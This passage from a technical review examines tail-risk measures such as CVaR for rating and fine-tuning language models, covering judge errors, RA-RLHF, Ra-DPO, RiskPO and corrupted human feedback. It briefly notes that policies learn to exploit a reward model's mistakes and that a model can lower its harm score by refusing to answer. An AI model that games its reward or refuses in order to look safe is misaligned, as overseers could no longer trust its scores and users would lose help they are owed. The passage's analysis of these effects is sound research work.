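| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
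| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

The results of Abhishek and colleagues do not support their claim that models with similar mean risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean risk is at least 2.8 times as high. The two measures rank the models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and their CVaRs differ by 8% with overlapping intervals. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although an appendix presents them as a pair for which the tail changes the decision.

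CVaR therefore added little to the comparison of these models, but the tail was more useful for diagnosis. In the worst 5% of prompts, bias accounted for 44% of the harm score for Llama 3.3 70B, while factual unreliability was the largest contributor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix first.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether a bad answer came from the prompt or from random variation in the model's answers. The prompt accounted for 26% of the variation in harm scores and the model for 14%. The remaining 60% includes both random variation between answers and differences in which prompts each model handles badly. Separating the two would require several answers to each prompt from each model.

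### When a harm rate and a CVaR carry the same information

If every answer is either harmful or not, the harm rate determines the CVaR over single answers, as the pass/fail formula shows, so converting one to the other adds no information. For example, Models C and D both have a harm rate of 1%, so at α = 0.05, a fifth of the worst 5% of each model's answers are harmful.

A CVaR can add information by grading severity, as SHARP does. Angell and colleagues' threshold discards some of that information, because scores of 0.75 and 1 both count as harmful.

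The other is to estimate a harm probability for each prompt and take the CVaR of those probabilities.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate over single answers | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful share of the worst 5% of single answers | 20% | 20% |
| Average harm probability on the worst 5% of prompts | 20% | 1% |

The measure in the last row distinguishes the two models even though each answer is classed only as harmful or harmless. It requires sampling each prompt repeatedly, but importance sampling reduces the compute needed. Neither team reports this measure.

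### Errors by the automatic judge

No one can read millions of answers, so these studies depend on automatic judges. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show how a judge's errors distort a rare rate. They wrote about posts on Pinterest, but the calculation is the same for a model's answers. If the true harm rate is θ, and the judge flags a share r of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, then

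measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When harmful answers are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the measured rate more than its misses do. If the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless answers roughly doubles the measured rate, while missing half of the harmful answers only halves it.

Actual judges are often much worse than this. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 judge set-ups wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations with AI companions. Judges can also be too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, three of four judge models had more missed violations than false alarms.

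An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind. But estimating a rare rate this way requires knowing f very precisely. If f is about 3% and must be known to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 11 million harmless answers. When the judge flags few answers, people can more easily check all of the flagged ones, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers the judge missed.

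The figures for repeated sampling are especially sensitive to false alarms, because a single one is enough to count a request as producing harm. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even from a perfectly safe model. The judge seems to have done better than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers, at least. Only 17.9% of requests appeared to produce harm, so the false-alarm rate cannot have exceeded about 1 in 50,000 if it was the same for every request. It may be higher for other models. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. All 43 were answers that began with a refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly, so a model that explains its refusals may look more dangerous than one that simply refuses.

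Importance sampling can magnify these errors. In the earlier example with a single harmful answer, the tested model refuses with probability 0.9999 and the related model with probability 0.8. A refusal therefore has a weight of about 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for the harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers as harmful, the estimated harm probability rises by 0.0025, which is 25 times the true value.

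Two of SHARP's three judges are also among the models it tests, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the best score. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and leaving out any one judge changed the order of at most 3 of the 55 pairs of models, so favouritism by one judge is unlikely to explain the ranking as a whole. But Abhishek and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgements, so mistakes shared by all three judges could have gone unnoticed. A model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer.

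### The choice of prompts

A harm rate or CVaR depends on the prompts as well as the model. The 313 requests in the repeated-sampling test are all for something harmful, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users would see harm. SHARP's prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns. Adding more difficult prompts would raise every model's CVaR even if the models stayed the same.

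*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines the prompt distribution explicitly. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into prompts, so everyone can test models on the same distribution. The method then approaches rare events in stages. It keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of 0.001. The method needed as few as 200 model answers for an estimate, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

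Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, not to harmful ones. They used greedy decoding, so they measured only the tail over prompts. The estimates varied considerably with the procedure used to generate the prompts, so they present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. To estimate that frequency, a developer needs prompts from actual use. They note that OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic conversations, but that this direct approach loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

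## Fine-tuning language models on tail objectives

Developers can train a language model to improve its tail outcomes instead of only measuring them. They usually adjust a finished model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. Developers then treat the language model as a policy that picks one token at a time, and train it to produce answers that score highly as a whole.

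The reward model is unreliable for answers unlike those that people compared, so developers penalise the language model for drifting from the version they started with, called the reference model. Let r be an answer's score, π its probability under the current model and π₀ its probability under the reference model. The return is then

G = r − β log(π/π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become more common than it was under the reference model loses some of its score, and one that has become rarer gains a bonus. On average, the log term is the relative entropy between the two models.

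### Keeping the worst completions

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) adds CVaR to this procedure. Its method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or harmless text. In each update, it generates one completion for each prompt in a batch. Early updates train on the whole batch, and later ones gradually narrow to the completions with the lowest returns, a schedule taken from CeSoR.

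In one tested setting, the method kept every completion for the first 30 updates, then steadily reduced the share it kept to α = 0.2 by 95% of the way through training. In a 200-update run, it would keep 60% of completions at update 110 and 20% from update 190 onwards.

RA-RLHF does not follow the CVaR policy gradient exactly, because it uses PPO, which compares each return with the prediction of a second network, the critic. It trains the critic on the kept completions too. In the earlier batch of ten, α = 0.2 would keep the returns of 2 and −20. If the critic predicted their average of −9 for both, the update would make the completion that returned 2 more likely, although it was the second worst of the ten. The CVaR policy gradient would give that completion a weight of zero. RA-RLHF can therefore reinforce the better completions in the tail, and behaves somewhat like ordinary RLHF on a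 selection of difficult prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In one, the model completes an IMDB film review and should make it positive. In the other two, the model continues online comments (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) and should avoid toxic language. Public classifiers scored the results. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

The table gives average scores on the worst prompts from a sample of 5,000. Higher is better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

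| Model | IMDB | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF did best on every task. The toxicity results are more certain than the IMDB result, where the gap is only about twice its standard error. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the IMDB tail score was −1.11 with RA-RLHF and −1.51 with RLHF, but this was a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

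The evaluators selected negative or toxic prompts and averaged the scores of the completions, so the average covers a tail of the prompts, not a tail of the answers to each prompt.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF also beat RLHF on average over all prompts. On IMDB, its average score was 1.57 with α = 0.4 and 1.76 with α = 0.2, the more risk-averse setting. But RA-RLHF was less fluent than RLHF. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF.

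### Why the ideal policy may be the same

As with the cautious agents on Atari, the higher average suggests that risk-neutral training ended before the model had finished learning. There is also a mathematical reason to expect little conflict between the two objectives.

Suppose that the reference model answers a prompt well (r = 1) with probability 0.9 and badly (r = −1) with probability 0.1, and that β = 1. The policy with the best average return multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The good answer's probability rises to 0.985 and the bad answer's falls to 0.0148. The good answer has a return of 1 − log(0.985/0.9) = 0.91. The bad answer has a return of −1 − log(0.0148/0.1), which is also 0.91, because its bonus for becoming rarer offsets its low score.

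This happens for any set of rewards. At the optimum of ordinary RLHF, every answer to a given prompt has the same return, so the CVaR of the return equals its mean. No other policy has a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and this policy already has the highest mean. The result also holds when the tail is taken over prompts and answers together. The tail then consists of the hardest prompts, and the policy already has the highest possible mean return on each of them.

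For every α, maximising the CVaR of G therefore has the same ideal solution as ordinary RLHF. Any practical gains over ordinary RLHF must come from training that has not converged, from a network that cannot optimise its responses to each prompt independently, or from departures from the CVaR objective, such as RA-RLHF's selection rule and automatic adjustment of β.

The ideal solution does change if developers apply CVaR to the score r alone and subtract the penalty afterwards. In the example, with α = 0.10, each bad answer counts ten times as much, and the ideal policy gives a bad answer with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 gives exactly the same policy. When scores take only two values, a smaller α works like a weaker penalty on drift. With graded scores, CVaR also shifts effort from mediocre answers to the worst ones, which a weaker penalty cannot do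 in the same way.

### One model for many risk levels

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended RA-RLHF to newer models and let users choose α after training. The main tests used Pythia-70M, with further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three are small compared with current commercial systems.

The model takes the risk level α as an input. A small network turns α into five weights for mixing five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of the smallest model. During training, the algorithm draws a random α for each prompt, samples several answers, and estimates the CVaR over those answers using a learned threshold, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

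The researchers trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M on Safe-RLHF, a safety task in which a public model scores how harmless each answer is.

| Training method | CVaR at α = 0.2 | at 0.4 | at 0.6 | at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
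| RA-RLHF, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Single risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matched four separately trained ones, but so did the model trained at α = 0.1, which was within 0.10 of the best result in every column. On this task, a user would gain little by choosing a higher α. The model trained at α = 0.9, the closest to ordinary RLHF, had the lowest CVaR even at α = 0.8, which again suggests that tail training improved learning in general.

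Some of these figures are inconsistent. For one model and one set of answers, the CVaRs at two levels determine the average score between those levels. The model trained at 0.5 would average (0.6 × 8.87 − 0.4 × 7.49)/0.2 = 11.6 between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but only 9.8 between the 60th and 80th. Scores cannot fall as the percentile rises, so the columns probably come from different samples or contain errors, and the large gaps in the table therefore matter more than the small ones.

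### Setting targets at chosen quantiles

CVaR applies one rule to the whole tail, whereas *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users specify how much the reward should improve at any chosen quantile. They can set several targets at once, or separate targets for different rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, enforces these targets by adding terms to the reward and then uses RLHF.

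A quantile target can be turned into a reward because it limits a probability. Requiring the 2% quantile of the score to be at least t means that at most about 2% of answers can score below t. This share is the average of a value that is 1 for each answer below t and 0 for the rest, so a fixed penalty λ for each answer below t can enforce the limit. The Lagrange multiplier in the constrained policy gradient works the same way.

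Suppose that, after ordinary RLHF, 10% of the answers to a prompt score below t, and the user wants 2%. Under the penalty for drift, the best policy divides the odds of such an answer by exp(λ/β). The odds must fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49, a factor of 5.4, so λ must be about 1.7β.

A quantile target penalises every answer below t equally. If a tenth of those answers were disastrous before training, a tenth still are, although all of them are now rarer. CVaR penalises answers in proportion to their distance below the threshold, so it reduces disastrous answers more than those just below it. Adding another quantile target lower in the distribution can have a similar effect.

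Wang, Du and colleagues tested their method on conversation and code generation, where the bad tail includes harmful replies and insecure programs. They report significantly better quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. Quantile targets suit a developer who can say what share of answers may fall below a given standard, but are less suitable when the severity of failures matters more than their frequency.

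### Applying a risk measure to each token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. At the optimum of RLHF, an answer's reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is therefore

u = β log(π/π₀) for the preferred answer − β log(π/π₀) for the other one.

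DPO minimises −log σ(u), where u is the difference in reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The logistic function σ turns this difference into a probability that people prefer the first answer. Training raises u by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a term for drift at each token. For every position in an answer, they consider the next tokens that the reference model might choose and compare their probabilities under the two models. The drift of an answer is

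D = sum over positions of Φ( log(π₀/π) ),

where Φ is a risk measure over the possible next tokens. An earlier method called TDPO uses the mean for Φ. The new method, Ra-DPO, uses nested CVaR or entropic risk, so a large change to a few tokens counts for more.

Suppose the reference model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and training changes these to 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The log ratios of reference to trained probability are 0, −0.21 and 3.00. Their mean under the reference model is only 0.04, but the average over the worst 5% is 1.2, because training made the third token 20 times less likely.

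The loss becomes −log σ(u − δ), where δ is β times the drift of the rejected answer minus β times the drift of the preferred one. Lowering this loss discourages drift along the rejected answer but encourages it along the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues introduced a second version to make training more stable. It treats the preferred answer's drift as a constant when computing the gradient, which removes the encouragement to drift, and it adds an adjustable weight to δ.

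The Ra-DPO experiments used GPT-2 Large on IMDB reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on the Anthropic HH dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues with human preferences. On the reviews, Ra-DPO predicted people's preferences at least about as well as TDPO and drifted less. On the dialogues, it almost always did better on both measures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models trained on dialogues against a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions. After a correction for length, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of comparisons, against 52.2% for the corresponding version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The paper names the opponent as GPT-4 in one place and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model in another. Only the Pythia model is plausible, since models this small would be very unlikely to beat GPT-4 in most comparisons.

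These results concern the risk of drifting from the reference model, not the risk of harm. If the reference model is harmful, staying close to it preserves the harm. The measure can also fail to detect new harm, because it weights tokens by their probability under the reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in a thousand and slightly reduces all the others. Every other token has a log ratio of about 0.001, so the mean and the CVaR both stay close to zero. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), written later that year by most of the same researchers, addresses safety.

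### RiskPO: a risk measure for better reasoning

Risk measures also have uses unrelated to harm. Ren, Jiang and colleagues used one in *RiskPO* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0.

The main comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also tends to make models overconfident early in training, so they produce less varied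 answers and stop discovering new solutions.

RiskPO groups five questions into a bundle and takes one answer to each, so the bundle's score ranges from 0 to 5. With the default settings, its objective, Mixed Value-at-Risk, gives extra weight to bundle scores in the lowest fifth, normal weight to those between the 20% and 80% quantiles, and no weight to those above the 80% quantile. The algorithm estimates the two quantiles as training proceeds.

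Suppose the quantiles are 1 and 4, and scores in the lowest fifth count double. Every answer in a bundle then receives the same weight:

| Right answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the update | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

As in the CVaR policy gradient, no weight is positive. A right answer raises its bundle's score, so on average the update lowers its probability less than a wrong answer's. If all the answers to one question are wrong, the weights still make those answers less likely, which encourages the model to try others. But the weights depend on the other four questions in each bundle and don't indicate which wrong answer was closest to correct.

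Bundling gives RiskPO graded scores from answers marked only right or wrong, but the goal is still higher average accuracy. A randomly chosen answer to a randomly chosen question is correct with probability equal to the model's average accuracy. The score of a bundle of five independent draws therefore has a binomial distribution that depends only on that average. A model that always solves 60% of questions and never solves the rest has the same distribution of bundle scores as one that solves every question 60% of the time. Raising average accuracy shifts the whole distribution upwards, so a model can score higher on Mixed Value-at-Risk only if its average accuracy is higher, and any advantage of RiskPO must come from how it learns.

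Ren and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind, based on entropy, which measures the variety of the model's answers. An update reduces entropy when it favours answers the model was already likely to give. RiskPO gives no further reward once a bundle scores above the upper quantile, so it does less to reinforce answers the model already gets right. Ren and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the model's confidence on easy and hard questions, RiskPO's updates preserve more entropy than those of mean-based methods. In training, entropy collapsed early with GRPO but stayed higher with RiskPO.

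The table compares accuracy on six mathematics tests for models with 1.5 billion parameters. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 79.2 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| DAPO | 30.0 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 60.8 | 81.8 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.7 |

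RiskPO's average is 6.2 points above GRPO's, but much of this comes from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 questions each, so a gain of 13.3 points on one of them is four more correct answers. On the other four tests, RiskPO averages 2.7 points more than GRPO and 1.7 more than DAPO. It beat GRPO by about one point on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams. On AMC and MATH500, RiskPO's lead grew as the models were allowed more attempts at each question, up to 16, which fits the claim that its answers are more varied.

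The bundle-size experiments support the idea that the risk measure alone does not help with pass/fail rewards. On two easier mathematics tests, RiskPO averaged 68.25% with bundles of five but 65.80% without bundling, below GRPO's 66.55%. A version that emphasised the best bundles instead of the worst improved faster for the first 50 updates, but then stalled at 54% on one of the tests, where the normal version reached 56%. This comparison is evidence about exploration rather than protection from rare failures, although Ren and colleagues see it as evidence for risk aversion.

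### Choosing either tail in image and molecule generation

A developer may want to improve a model's worst outputs or its best ones. The best ones can matter more in molecule design, where one exceptional candidate can be worth more than many average ones. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers both goals for diffusion and flow models, which generate images or molecules by gradually transforming random noise. Maximising the lower CVaR improves the worst outputs, and maximising the upper CVaR (the average of the best outputs) favours rare successes.

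In Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning, the developer finds a single threshold from samples of the original model, then runs ordinary fine-tuning once with a changed reward. An earlier general method needed a series of fine-tuning runs.

This works because of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed threshold y, maximising the lower CVaR of the score with a separate penalty for drift is ordinary fine-tuning with the reward −(y − r)⁺/α. The best result of such fine-tuning has a known formula, which gives the value of each threshold as

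y + β log E₀[ exp( −(y − r)⁺/(αβ) ) ].

E₀ is the average over samples from the original model, so the developer can compare thresholds before training. In the earlier example with scores of 1 and −1, the best threshold at α = 0.10 is 1. The changed reward is 0 for the good answer and −20 for the bad one, which reduces the probability of the bad answer to 2 in 10 billion.

The calculation is harder for the upper tail, where the exponent is positive. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, a sample one point above the threshold contributes exp(100) to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the few best samples the developer happens to have.

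*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* covers experiments on text-to-image generation and molecular design, and reports using about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The derivation applies equally to a language model with the same kind of penalty, because nothing in it is specific to images.

### The tail of a learned reward

Training on the tail assumes that the lowest-scoring answers are really the worst. In RLHF, an answer can also get a low score because its prompt is difficult or because the reward model scored it wrongly.

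Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful. The reward model gives a very low score to 90 of them, but also to 1% of the harmless answers, which is 999. Only 8% of the answers with very low scores are then harmful. CVaR training at α = 0.01 would use only the 1,000 lowest-scoring answers, whereas ordinary training would use all 100,000. More than nine-tenths of the CVaR updates would therefore suppress harmless answers, and the other ten harmful answers would be left out because their scores were too high.

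A reward model trained on human comparisons may also misidentify which prompts are difficult. People compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices reveal only differences in reward within that prompt. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A tail taken over many prompts depends on these arbitrary offsets, so it may consist of prompts the reward model happens to score low. Liu and colleagues avoid this by computing the CVaR separately for each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid it by using classifiers that score text directly, but those classifiers are also flawed. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the RA-RLHF model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The score improves from −1.50 with RLHF to +0.69, but the review no longer makes sense.

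Errors also become more serious as training proceeds. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) cites evidence that policies learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and that the gap between learned and true reward grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. Where a smaller α acts like a weaker penalty on this drift, it can therefore increase the exploitation that makes the tail unreliable.

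*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction between human ratings and machine scores of harm, and points out that RLHF targets the machine scores. It instead calibrates the model so that the risk in human ratings stays below a chosen limit. The model can always meet the limit by refusing to answer, but if it may not refuse, stricter limits are more demanding to meet.

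Liu and colleagues tested whether their gains depended on the original reward model by using a different language model, Gemma 4, to rate the answers for safety. On the Safe-RLHF task, the unmodified model won none of the comparisons with their single model, and RA-RLHF models trained at the tested levels won 52% to 56% of them. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning did more than exploit one reward model. The result reveals little about the tail, because a win rate measures how often one answer is better, not how bad the worst answers are. Liu and colleagues call for human evaluation because a learned reward is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

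### When some of the feedback is wrong

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) addresses one source of reward error, corrupted human judgements. In the paper's model, the learner completes K trajectories one at a time, and a person says whether each is better than a fixed reference trajectory. An adversary can reverse up to C of these judgements. The learner has to maximise static CVaR under the true reward.

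False labels matter more for CVaR than for the mean, because CVaR can multiply an error in a tail trajectory's estimated reward by up to 1/α.

The proposed algorithm limits the influence of any single judgement. It describes each trajectory by a list of features and tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of them. A false label does the most damage when there is little other evidence, so the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in that situation. It sets each weight before receiving the label, so the adversary cannot manipulate the weight. It then widens its range of plausible rewards to allow for C false labels and plans optimistically within that range, using the budget method.

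When the learner knows the transition probabilities, its total regret over K trajectories is at most of order

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features and κ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. The first term comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from false labels. At α = 0.05, the first is about 4.5 times as large as it would be for the mean, and the second is 20 times as large.

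The effect of false labels on the average regret disappears as the learner collects more data if their number stays fixed, but persists if they make up a fixed share of all labels. With 1% of labels reversed and α = 0.05, the second term contributes 0.2 × d/κ per trajectory however long training lasts, compared with 0.01 × d/κ for the mean.

The contribution is mainly theoretical. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the algorithm had consistently lower regret than a version without the weights. These results support the weighting scheme, but they do not show that it would make a large language model safer. The planner also has to consider every combination of state and budget, which is impossible when the states are all the texts a language model might write.

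The theory answers only part of the objection to learned rewards. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people's unaltered choices reflect that reward, and that the learner has an upper limit on the number of false labels. The first assumption fails if the reward model lacks a feature needed to recognise some kind of harm, and the second fails if the people who make the comparisons share a prejudice. The weighting scheme also slows learning about rare harms, because few comparisons involve them and the algorithm therefore gives those comparisons less weight.
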